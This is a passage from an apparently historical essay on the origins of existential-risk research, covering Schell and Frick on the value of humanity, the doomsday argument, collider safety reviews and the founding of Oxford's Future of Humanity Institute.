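The journalist Jonathan Schell had offered such a reason two years before Parfit's book. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) distinguished the deaths of living people from the extinction of the species, two losses that a nuclear war would cause together. He imagined a war that kills billions but leaves a few million survivors, after which humanity may eventually recover its numbers. He also imagined a chemical that sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so that the species dies out without anyone's life being shortened. Schell called the loss of the species a second death and thought it in a sense even larger than the deaths of everyone alive.

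Schell explained the loss with an idea from the philosopher Hannah Arendt. Each of us has a private realm of thoughts and feelings that ends when we die. We also share a common world of cities, institutions, arts, sciences and languages, which existed before us and should outlast us. Much of what people do makes sense only within this common world. A scientist adds to a body of knowledge that others will use, and citizens give their lives for a country they expect to survive them. Extinction would end the common world, and Schell argued that the threat of extinction already damages the lives of people who will never see it happen.

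This gives people alive now a reason to care that doesn't require calculating the happiness of the unborn, but it may not apply to everyone. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the strongest reasons for prolonging the species are partial ones, which arise from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species sooner.

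Schell thought that no scale could measure what extinction would destroy. People apply standards of usefulness, justice, beauty and the common good to things within human life, and those standards no longer apply once there are no people. He wrote that humanity is the measurer "and is himself measureless". He used this argument to answer the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who had written in 1958 that all life may be staked for the sake of a life worth living. Schell replied that humanity cannot sacrifice itself as a person can, because it has no others to die for.

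Schell's prose is full of religious references. He compared nuclear knowledge to the fruit that Adam and Eve ate, and argued from the Gospels that no Christian could justify destroying the world. He also attacked fundamentalists who identified nuclear war with Armageddon, arguing that a meaningless slaughter by human beings would have nothing in common with a day of perfect justice. These passages address believers in their own terms, but his argument from the common world doesn't depend on them. The philosophers Günther Anders and Hans Jonas had also written about the possible end of humanity. Beard and Torres count Schell's work among the journalism that helped build the field.

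Schell's refusal to measure is a drawback when someone has to choose between risks. He held that nothing could justify extinguishing mankind, but also that preventing extinction does not justify every crime. Arthur Compton could not have used either principle to decide whether to accept a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Bostrom's arithmetic does give an answer to such questions, but the answer depends heavily on the numbers he puts in.

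### Frick on the value of humanity

Johann Frick, then a philosopher at Princeton, later developed a reply that keeps Narveson's neutrality. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the right response to such a thing is to sustain it. People who want to save an endangered species or a great painting often think this way, and they need not believe that the world would be better with twice as many paintings.

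On this view, Parfit's second difference is still special, because humanity survives a war that leaves 48 million people alive but not one that kills everyone. The view also escapes the Repugnant Conclusion, since it gives no reason to add more and more people whose lives are barely worth living. But because the value it places on humanity does not grow with the number of future lives, it cannot support Bostrom's claim that a small reduction in risk outweighs almost anything else. A person could accept that humanity is immensely valuable and still weigh its survival against justice or the relief of present suffering.

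Frick's argument also needs an account of what has to survive. *‘Humanity’*, an essay on the concept, observes that he leaves this open, and that people tend to speak of humanity as a kind of corporate body, separate from the human beings who make it up. If 10³⁸ happy simulated minds, Bostrom's largest figure, filled the supercluster and no biological humans remained, a utilitarian who accepted that the minds were conscious would call this an enormous success. Someone who values humanity for its own sake would first have to decide whether humanity had survived.

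## Cosmologists, the doomsday argument and the odds of survival, 1973 to 2010

Parfit, Schell and Bostrom explained what humanity would lose by dying out, but their arguments don't show how likely extinction is. In the early 1980s a cosmologist proposed a way to estimate the danger without examining specific threats such as bombs, viruses or asteroids. He used reasoning that physicists had developed to explain why the universe is as old as it is.

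### Anthropic reasoning

In 1937 Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum theory, noticed that two enormous numbers roughly agree. The electrical force between a proton and an electron is about 10³⁹ times as strong as the gravity between them, and the age of the universe is also about 10³⁹, measured in the time light takes to cross an electron. Dirac inferred that gravity weakens as the universe ages. As Kragh recounts in *The Road to the Anthropic Principle* (2010), the Princeton physicist Robert Dicke later found a less drastic explanation. Physicists need carbon, which stars produce and scatter, so nobody could have measured the age of the universe when it was much younger, and nobody will be around to measure it once the stars have burned out. Anyone who measures it will therefore get a figure close to the lifetime of a star, which is about 10³⁹ in the same unit.

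Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that we exist as observers at a particular place and time. The theoretical physicist Brandon Carter named it the "anthropic principle" in a talk in Kraków on 12 September 1973. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983), he regretted the word "anthropic", since the principle would apply equally to observers on other planets, and suggested "self-selection" instead. He illustrated it with a farmer who is losing wheat from a barn and suspects either mice or rats. The farmer sets a trap and catches a mouse, but this isn't evidence against rats, because the trap was too small to catch one.

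Our own existence works like the mousetrap when people ask how common life is. The one habitable planet we know well has life on it, but this doesn't show that life starts easily, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where it had started, however rare such planets are. Carter went further and argued that intelligent life is probably rare. It took about 4 billion years to evolve here, and a star like the Sun burns steadily for about 10 billion years. There is no obvious reason why these two timescales should be similar. If intelligent life typically took much less time to evolve, we would expect to have appeared earlier. If it typically takes far longer than a star allows, it never evolves on nearly all planets, and on the few where it does, it must appear within the star's lifetime, as we did.

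Kragh finds that earlier arguments of this kind almost always belonged to natural theology, which looks for God's purposes in nature. In 1686 the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle argued that comets' orbits are tilted because otherwise comets would have destroyed life on Earth. Carter's argument did not require a purpose, because wherever observers exist, they will find conditions that suit them. He left the question of whether the devil had faked the fossil record to theologians, since the answer would not affect science. He was less confident of his "strong" principle, which applies the same reasoning to the basic constants of physics.

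### A talk in Cambridge

Carter first applied the principle to humanity's future at a meeting in Cambridge organised by Martin Rees, his former classmate. He recalled in *Doomsday Revisited* (Carter, 2022) that he was 40 at the time. He assumed that each of us is equally likely to be in the position of any human who ever lives. If so, we should expect roughly as many people still to come as have already lived.

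He also assumed that the population had always doubled about every 35 years. With growth like that, the people alive at any moment make up a large share of everyone who has ever lived, so if our position in history is typical, growth must stop within a few generations. Before he could publish this, he saw from United Nations estimates that the assumption was wrong, because early doublings had taken far longer than recent ones. There had been about ten doublings, and about 10 billion people had lived during each, which makes 100 billion people so far. Carter now expects about 100 billion more.

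At roughly 130 million births a year, 100 billion people would be born in under 800 years. But the argument limits the number of people, not years, and Carter points out that a much smaller population could last much longer. He also finds some comfort in the argument, because we would be somewhat unusual if we were alive for the final catastrophe. A world war in our lifetimes would involve about 10 billion people, a minority of those still to come.

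Carter never published the original argument. According to *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (Bostrom, 2000), the philosopher John Leslie heard rumours of it from the physicist Frank Tipler and published it in 1989. The physicists Holger Nielsen and Richard Gott published their own versions, apparently independently. Philosophers have therefore spent decades arguing mostly about Leslie's reconstruction of a talk by Carter, who had withdrawn his first conclusion. Bostrom wrote his doctoral thesis on the argument, finishing it two years before he named existential risk.

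### From 5% to 98%

Suppose there are only two possibilities: the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Suppose also that, after considering wars, diseases and everything else we know, we give the smaller total a 5% chance. Now we take into account that we are roughly the 100 billionth humans to be born. If we could equally well have been anyone, the chance of having exactly this birth rank is one in 200 billion on the smaller total and one in 200 trillion on the larger. Our rank is a thousand times more likely if the total is small. By Bayes's theorem, the new probability of the smaller total is

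0.05 × 1,000 ÷ (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.98.

So the 5% chance becomes 98%. The exact rank doesn't matter as long as it is below 200 billion. Bostrom compares the reasoning to drawing a ball from an urn that holds either ten numbered balls or a million. If the ball is number 7, the urn almost certainly holds ten.

The result depends on the starting estimate. Someone who gave the smaller total one chance in a thousand would end up giving it only 50%. The result also depends on considering just two totals that are so far apart. The critics Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver spread their estimates evenly over totals up to about 2 trillion, and Bostrom notes that the argument still cuts the expected total by nearly half. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* develops a milder version, closer to Carter's published principles, in which we are uncertain how often species like ours die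 early. Starting from even odds, the standard calculation raises the chance of an early end to 99.9%, but the milder one gives between 66% and 97% in the paper's four examples.

Leslie accepted the doomsday argument but, by Bostrom's account, still thought humanity had a 70% chance of colonising the galaxy, because he had started out fairly confident about its prospects. The argument is a reason to raise one's estimate of the risk of extinction, but the initial estimate has to come from elsewhere.

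### Gott's version

Gott, an astrophysicist, tried to do without a starting estimate. In a 1993 paper in *Nature*, he reasoned that if we observe something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that we are not in the first or last 2.5% of it. At the early limit, 39 times as much time lies ahead as behind. At the late limit, only one thirty-ninth as much does. With 95% confidence, therefore,

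past ÷ 39 < future < past × 39.

Our species is about 200,000 years old, so Gott's method gives it between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. The same method gives a 50% chance that the wall would last between about 3 and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

One success proves little, and Bostrom has good reason to distrust the method, because it ignores everything else we know. A terrorist on the way to Stonehenge with a truckload of explosives, for example, should not predict from the monument's age that it will last thousands more years. Gott himself warned against using the formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last.

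Gott's estimate also depends on whether we measure human history in years or births. If we use years, his reasoning gives humanity about one chance in 2,000 of ending within a century. If we use births, with 100 billion so far and another 13 billion in the next hundred years, the chance is about one in nine. Bostrom explains that births are the right unit because the population has grown and most people live late in human history. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), a later defence of the doomsday argument, puts the risk of global catastrophe above 0.2% a year, or about 18% a century. Gott's well-known range of 5,100 to 7.8 million years is reassuring by comparison, mainly because it is based on years rather than births.

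### Is our existence evidence?

The main objection to the doomsday argument is that it ignores the evidence of our own existence. If 200 trillion people will live, there are a thousand times as many chances for any one of us to exist as there are if only 200 billion will. On this view, we should therefore favour the larger total before we consider our birth rank. Dennis Dieks proposed this in 1992, and Olum defended it in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000).

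The two effects cancel exactly. The odds of the smaller total start at 1 to 19, a probability of 5%. Taking our existence as evidence lowers them to 1 to 19,000, and our low birth rank then raises them a thousandfold, back to 1 to 19. Bostrom calls the extra premise the self-indication assumption.

Olum explains the disagreement with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom's reasoning makes heads 99% likely, because everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails. Olum thinks you should have leaned heavily towards tails before you saw your room number, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing the number then brings you back to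 even odds. He treats us as if we had been drawn from a pool of possible people, whereas his opponents reason as if we had been certain to exist.

Bostrom replies that the assumption has a consequence hardly anyone would accept. In his example, physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, one with a trillion trillion observers and the other with a trillion times as many. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because our existence already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely. Olum suggests that a theory's starting probability might deserve to be lower in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, but that looks like an adjustment made to rescue the assumption.

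The doomsday argument has consequences that are just as strange. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding and damaging the Earth. We resolve to settle space and multiply enormously if it explodes, and to stay at home if it doesn't. If the star exploded, we would then be among the very earliest humans, so according to the argument, our resolution makes the explosion unlikely. Olum adds that the same reasoning would apply even if the star had already exploded but its light had not yet reached us.

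In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković argue that a developed theory of observers lets people reject both the doomsday argument and Olum's assumption. Bostrom built such a theory in his thesis, in which the conclusion depends on which observers we compare ourselves with. This avoids the unwelcome results, but it lets people choose the comparison that suits them.

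The dispute continues. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, accept the doomsday shift but consider it modest, and they reject the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. They argue that the choice of comparison group makes no real difference as long as the group is large enough for the question. They disagree with the statistician Radford Neal, who holds that our birth rank only rules out totals smaller than itself, which would leave the 5% unchanged. One objection is that the last person alive, reasoning backwards in the same way, would conclude that few people had ever lived. They reply that any statistical method misleads someone with very unusual data.

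Until somebody resolves this, 98% and 5% are both defensible answers to the same question, and a government could not set policy on that basis. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* offers slightly more practical advice, which is to accept the cancellation for dangers peculiar to us and worry more about dangers that would affect civilisations everywhere. For example, we should take more seriously the possibility that exploding stars are deadlier than we think, but we should not fear one particular star more than before.

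### Leslie's survey and Rees's even odds

The doomsday argument only revises an existing estimate of the danger, so Leslie had to make one. A large part of his book *The End of the World* (1996) surveys what might kill everyone. *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999), a later summary, includes new diseases, genetic engineering, nanotechnology, computers that replace people entirely, and physics experiments at very high energies. It also includes the arguments of philosophers who see no duty to keep the human race going, which could be dangerous if people acted on them. Bostrom reports that Leslie put the chance of extinction within 200 years at about 5%, before taking the doomsday argument into account.

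The book weakens the claim that nobody treated extinction risks as a single class before 2002. The doomsday argument applies to the total danger from all causes, so anyone who uses it has to add the risks together, as Leslie did six years before Bostrom's paper. He was a professional philosopher, but his interest in cosmology came partly from the philosophy of religion. The Lifeboat Foundation's *John Leslie, M.Litt. (Oxford), F.R.S.C* notes that he had defended the Platonic theory that the cosmos might exist because of an ethical requirement.

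Rees reached a larger audience with *Our Final Century* (2003), published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*. He covered nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, nanotechnology, intelligent machines, environmental damage and asteroids. He worried most that new technology, especially biotechnology, would let a few people do the kind of harm that once required a superpower. He put the odds that our present civilisation will survive to the end of the century at "no better than 50-50".

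In an interview for Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, Rees explained that he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. Rees's estimate, the most famous number in the early literature, is therefore an estimate of global catastrophic risk, and he put the existential part of it much lower. Readers can easily mistake it for a forecast of extinction.

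The figure is a personal judgement. Rees told Vision that he had put the book together from lecture notes and quoted experts where he could, writing as a concerned scientist rather than as an astronomer. He also said his even odds showed he was "very open-minded" about how the century would go, so the number seems partly an admission of ignorance. Jon Turney, reviewing the book for the *Independent*, called it "pretty much guesswork" given the nature of the dangers (*Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, Turney, 2003). The former diplomat Crispin Tickell wrote in *A darker future for our pale blue dot* that he had more faith in human ingenuity. The philosopher A. C. Grayling found no scaremongering in the book and called it calm and well informed in his review, *Apocalypse Now*.

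Turney is right about the number, though a well-informed person's guess can still be useful. But neither outcome could show this guess to be wrong, because it gave even odds. Rees made one prediction that events could test. In 2002 he bet $1,000 that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020. Covid-19 had killed more than a million by the deadline, but scientists dispute whether it came from a laboratory, so the bet has been hard to settle.

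Cosmology contributed a sense of time more than evidence about the threats. In an essay for *Times Higher Education*, Rees wrote that many people still see humanity as a culmination, while cosmologists know that more time lies ahead than behind. If life is also as rare as Carter thought, a disaster this century might matter far beyond the Earth. This resembles Parfit's reasoning about the length of the future, and neither argument needs a religious premise.

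### Brookhaven and the surviving Moon

Particle physics gave these ideas a practical test. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. A letter to *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he also mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing "strange" quarks. Under some assumptions, a strangelet could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this implausible, but newspapers took up the story.

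The laboratory commissioned a safety review from four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* examined three dangers. They found that gravity in the collisions would be too weak to make a black hole by a factor of at least 10²². A dangerous strangelet would have to meet four conditions, each of which experts thought unlikely. One was a negative electric charge, without which it would not attract atomic nuclei.

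The third danger was vacuum decay. Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision could trigger a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The reviewers relied on a 1983 calculation by Rees and Piet Hut, who compared the collider with natural collisions between cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. They counted about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and none had triggered vacuum decay. The collider would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over its lifetime. Dividing that by the number of natural collisions gives a total risk of at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

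The reviewers made a similar argument from the Moon. Cosmic rays have struck its surface for billions of years, producing about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. But a strangelet made there would move fast and might break up, while one made by two beams meeting head-on could be almost at rest. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* avoids this problem by considering head-on collisions in space. Dangerous strangelets from these would end up inside stars and make them explode, and astronomers see few such explosions. The resulting limit on the risk was about 2 in a billion per year.

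With 6 billion people alive, that limit allows an expected loss of 12 lives a year, not counting future generations. Kent compared it with established policy on radiation hazards and concluded that the risk should not exceed about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, which is 2 million times stricter, even if future lives count for nothing. Jaffe and colleagues declined to set an acceptable limit and relied mainly on the physics, which they thought excluded a disaster whatever the astronomical evidence showed.

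### Observers on lucky planets

The argument from survival has a flaw, which Carter's mousetrap illustrates. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, who later co-founded an institute on such risks, pointed out that nobody can observe their own planet's destruction. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the remaining observers would all live in regions that had escaped, and might wrongly conclude from their long and peaceful history that they were safe. This undermines Hut and Rees's calculation, because if any of those 10⁴⁷ collisions had destroyed our region, nobody would be here to count them.

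Tegmark and Bostrom replaced it with a limit based on when the Earth formed. If catastrophes were frequent, few regions would survive for long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years in any one place. Since nature produces the relevant collisions at least a thousand times as often as colliders do, the risk from colliders is below 10⁻¹² a year. This limit is still small, but for vacuum decay it is more than a trillion trillion times weaker than the previous one.

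Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that the Earth's late formation proves nothing about most of the dangers. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet, so a high rate of impacts would not favour early planets over late ones. The objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which would ruin a region whether or not it contained planets. In their revised text, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the Earth's formation date mainly for vacuum decay. For the other dangers, they rely on the survival of other planets and old stars, whose destruction we could have observed. Kent also pointed out that, on cautious assumptions, natural collisions outnumber those in colliders by a factor of only ten, and that even a risk of 10⁻¹² falls well short of normal safety standards.

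The same bias affects the record of ordinary natural disasters, as *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) explains with the example of a supervolcano. To use invented numbers, suppose an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in some period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of every 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption and 5 have an eruption with survivors. People looking back will therefore find traces of an eruption in only 5 of the 55 histories with survivors, or about 9%, although eruptions happen in half of all histories. The bias is largest for the deadliest events, which researchers studying extinction most want to measure.

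Tegmark and Bostrom began their paper at a workshop that the John Templeton Foundation helped to organise. The foundation, which awards the religion prize that Rees later won, had earlier given Bostrom a research grant. The paper has no religious premise, but some of the funding for this supposedly secular line of research came from a source with religious interests.

### When the safety argument is wrong

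Brookhaven's collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found the flaw in its safety case. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, drew a general lesson from it. When a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, it gives only the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

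If the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves one chance in a thousand of disaster, the second part of the sum is one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Their guess about flaws is reasonable. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to leading journals. The strangelet analysis needed about 30 steps, and even one chance in 10,000 of an error at each would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of being unsound.

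This makes extremely small numbers hard to believe. Physicists have never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the larger machine at CERN near Geneva. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the overall risk could be that low only if the chance of disaster, given that error, were below 10⁻³⁶.

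CERN's own *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found no basis for concern. Ord and colleagues praised a companion analysis by Mangano and Steven Giddings because each of its arguments covered some of the cases in which the one before it failed. Mangano and Giddings first argued that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they did not evaporate, they should also keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth. If they were neutral instead, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues still wanted more work done before CERN started the machine, including a search by a separate team for ways it could go wrong.

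The weakest part of Ord and colleagues' case is their estimate of the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. They thought it would be too bold to put this below 0.15% without a substantive argument. But a mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues had made this point about strangelets, arguing that the assumptions that defeat the evidence from the Moon do not make a dangerous strangelet more likely, and that it would still have to meet all four conditions. Most physicists would probably say that this is the substantive argument Ord and colleagues asked for. The formula is right, but for colliders the answer depends on physicists' judgement of a probability that nobody can measure.

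It matters more where experts already disagree about the danger. Huw Price, the philosopher who co-founded the Cambridge centre with Rees, later reduced the principle to a slogan in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), an article about artificial intelligence. He meant that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He accepts that this could prohibit almost anything if people invent large enough harms, so he relies on the experts who raise the concern.

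The Large Hadron Collider began its main research programme in 2010 and has run for years without a disaster. By Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would have survived a disaster to observe it. It counts for more on Olum's assumption, because a safe collider leaves more people alive to ask whether it is safe.

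## The field gets a name and its first institutes, 2002 to 2014

By the end of the 1990s, philosophers had explained why extinction would be a special loss, cosmologists had argued about its odds, and programmers had described a machine that might cause it. These groups were largely separate, but the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom took part in all of them and brought their work together under one name.

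Tom Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a book chapter about Bostrom and his institute, describes Bostrom's unusually broad education. His first degree, at the University of Gothenburg, covered philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence. He then did postgraduate work in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, and wrote his doctoral thesis on anthropic reasoning. In 1998, while still a student, he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association.

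The people he thanked in his 2002 paper came from the same mix of circles. They included the philosophers John Leslie and Peter Singer, the cosmologists Milan Cirkovic and Ken Olum, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Brian Atkins, who had helped fund Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

### The 2002 paper

In April 2001 Bostrom, a university philosopher, first presented the paper that named the field, in a talk in Palo Alto at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. In a note the institute posted under the title *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he called the written version "beefed-up", asked for comments, and wondered whether the institute might turn it into a white paper. He published it in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a peer-reviewed online journal founded in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

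Leslie had already added up the threats to human survival in 1996, but Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about these threats. He went further than Leslie and argued that the threats belong together because the usual ways of managing risk don't work on them. People learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, which is impossible with a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. Safety from extinction is also a global public good. Everyone benefits from it, whoever pays, so markets and single governments will probably provide too little.

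Bostrom's definition excludes even the worst disasters in history. He called the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" because none of them had changed the long-term fate of the species, though he acknowledged that they were tragic for the people affected.

The paper's other innovation was to count the loss of humanity's potential as a disaster of the same class as extinction. Bostrom described that potential in terms of "posthumans", future beings with much greater mental and physical abilities and much longer lives than ours. He sorted existential disasters into four outcomes, taking the names partly from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper:

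1. A bang is a sudden disaster that wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth. For example, somebody releases self-copying machines the size of bacteria, and they eat the biosphere.
2. A crunch leaves people alive but permanently unable to become posthuman. For example, industrial civilisation collapses and the survivors cannot rebuild it, because earlier generations have used up the coal, oil and ores that are easy to reach.
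3. A shriek produces a posthuman world that contains only a sliver of what was possible and desirable. For example, the first person to have their mind copied into a computer improves their own intelligence so quickly that nobody can catch up, and then stops anyone else from following.
4. A whimper is the slow disappearance of everything valuable from a posthuman civilisation.

Bostrom's main example of a whimper is evolution among digital minds, which could evolve far faster than people because they could copy themselves almost instantly. Minds that spent everything on work and reproduction might multiply faster than those that spent some of their resources on play, art or friendship, and so crowd them out. The future may then fill up with productive minds that do nothing we would recognise as worthwhile and may not even be conscious. Bostrom thought that only a single coordinating authority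 could prevent this, because any society that protected its less productive minds would lose ground to societies that didn't. He described the argument as a suggestive narrative rather than a proof.

Bostrom considered bangs much more likely than crunches and gave shrieks a substantial probability. Among the bangs, he ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that will be shut down third. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%. He called this figure his subjective opinion and gave no calculation or time frame.

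The four outcomes depend on a view of humanity's purpose. If people stayed much as they are, lived contentedly for another million years and then died out, Bostrom's scheme would class this as a crunch, of the type he called "technological arrest", though many would call it a success. That verdict follows from the classification, in which three of the four outcomes refer to posthumanity, and not from the definition of existential risk, which refers only to potential, a term readers can interpret for themselves.

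In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) offered an improved classification of outcomes: extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. He also replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", meaning roughly the greatest achievable economic productivity and control over nature. The new wording sounds less transhumanist, but a contented humanity that stops inventing things would still count as an existential catastrophe.

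### A rule for choosing

The 2002 paper ends with a rule of thumb that Bostrom named Maxipok: maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. No action removes every existential risk, so every action has extinction as its worst case. Bostrom wrote that maximin therefore implies everyone should start partying, because the best choice would be whatever people would enjoy most if extinction were imminent.

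Maxipok is demanding because it can require choosing a programme that is expected to save fewer present lives. In a hypothetical choice, one programme would save 10 million lives from disease, and another, at the same cost, would lower the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9%. With a world population of about 6.3 billion in 2002, the second would save an expected 6.3 million of those people, but under Maxipok it is still the better choice. Defending that choice requires counting something besides present lives, such as the future generations in Parfit's and Sagan's arguments.

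The rule also treats all okay outcomes alike. A world war that kills a billion people counts as "okay" if civilisation eventually recovers, just as a century of peace does. Bostrom recognised that people have other moral aims and claimed only that the rule helps them set priorities. Those priorities still led him to conclude that if a country insisted on developing a technology that could destroy the biosphere, and refused all regulation after every attempt at persuasion had failed, other states should be ready to attack it before the danger became visible. He added that they might owe its people compensation.

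### Oxford, 2005

Bostrom moved from Yale to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow and looked for funding to work on these subjects full-time. Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher interested in human enhancement, told him that James Martin was planning to fund research about the future. Martin had made a fortune in information technology, written more than 100 books, and produced a documentary in which Bostrom appeared. Ough reports a story that the university seated the two men together at a donor dinner and that Bostrom won Martin over, but adds that Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

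In 2005 Martin, a computing entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, the university's largest donation up to then. A small part of it, enough to support a few people for three years, funded the Future of Humanity Institute, which belonged to both the philosophy faculty and Martin's new interdisciplinary school. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a final report written after the institute closed, Sandberg (2024) considers it surprising that the institute ever started. Academic funders usually want a prestigious topic, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and the institute had none of these.

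Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers Bostrom hired, had a doctorate in computational neuroscience and knew Bostrom from the Extropians' email list. Both men lived for a time in Derek Parfit's house. Toby Ord, a computer scientist who had turned to philosophy, was another early recruit. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose book on molecular machines had inspired the Extropians, joined later.

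The institute's first large project was about human enhancement. From 2006 to 2008 the European Union paid Oxford researchers to study the ethics of drugs and technologies that improve thinking. The institute listed catastrophic risk as one of its four research programmes on the website for Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book. With three paid researchers besides the director, the institute produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg admits they wrote some of these to satisfy funders. In November 2006 they started a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, from which the forum LessWrong later grew.

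### Who wrote *Global Catastrophic Risks*

Cirkovic, who worked at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, got the idea for a book on global catastrophes while visiting Oxford in 2004. He and Bostrom published it in 2008, and the institute held a conference on the subject that July. In an informal survey there, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, though people who attend such a conference may be more worried than most.

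In their introduction, Bostrom and Cirkovic asked whether such different dangers made sense as one topic, and gave three reasons for thinking they did. Asteroid impacts, huge eruptions and nuclear war all do their damage in the same way, by filling the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight. The same errors of judgement distort people's estimates of many risks. And anyone with a limited budget has to compare dangers, since a precaution against one may make another worse.

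The book also provides a direct way to test the claim that philosophers, cosmologists and computer scientists started the field. It includes biographies of 26 contributors, counting Martin Rees, who wrote the foreword. They divide as follows by their main line of work in 2008.

| Main field | Number | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 1 | Bostrom |
| Cosmology and astrophysics | 4 | Adams, Cirkovic, Dar, Rees |
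| Computer science and AI | 2 | Phoenix, Yudkowsky |
| Other physics, astronomy, climate and geology | 5 | Allen, Frame, Napier, Rampino, Wilczek |
| Biology and medicine | 3 | Kilbourne, Nouri, Wills |
| Social science and law | 4 | Caplan, Hanson, Hughes, Posner |
| Terrorism and weapons policy | 4 | Ackerman, Chyba, Cirincione, Potter |
| Engineering, insurance and technology policy | 3 | Haimes, Taylor, Treder |

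Only seven of the 26, or 27%, come from the three disciplines. Some classifications are debatable. Chris Phoenix had a master's degree in computer science but wrote about nanotechnology, and Christopher Chyba held a post in both astrophysics and international affairs. A generous count could add Chyba, the astronomer William Napier, the physicist Frank Wilczek and the bioethicist James Hughes, but the total would still be only 11, or 42%.

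The editors needed specialists for some chapters, such as a virologist for plagues and a climate scientist for warming, but those specialists arguably did not create the field. The eight background chapters are therefore a fairer test of the claim, because they deal with questions common to many risks. Fred Adams, Cirkovic and Yudkowsky wrote three of them, and an evolutionary biologist, a sociologist, a systems engineer, an insurance expert and a judge wrote the other five. The claim fits the book's editors better, since they were a philosopher and a cosmologist. They argued for treating the risks as a single subject, but they drew most of what they knew about particular dangers from other disciplines.

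### Cambridge, 2012, and Boston, 2014

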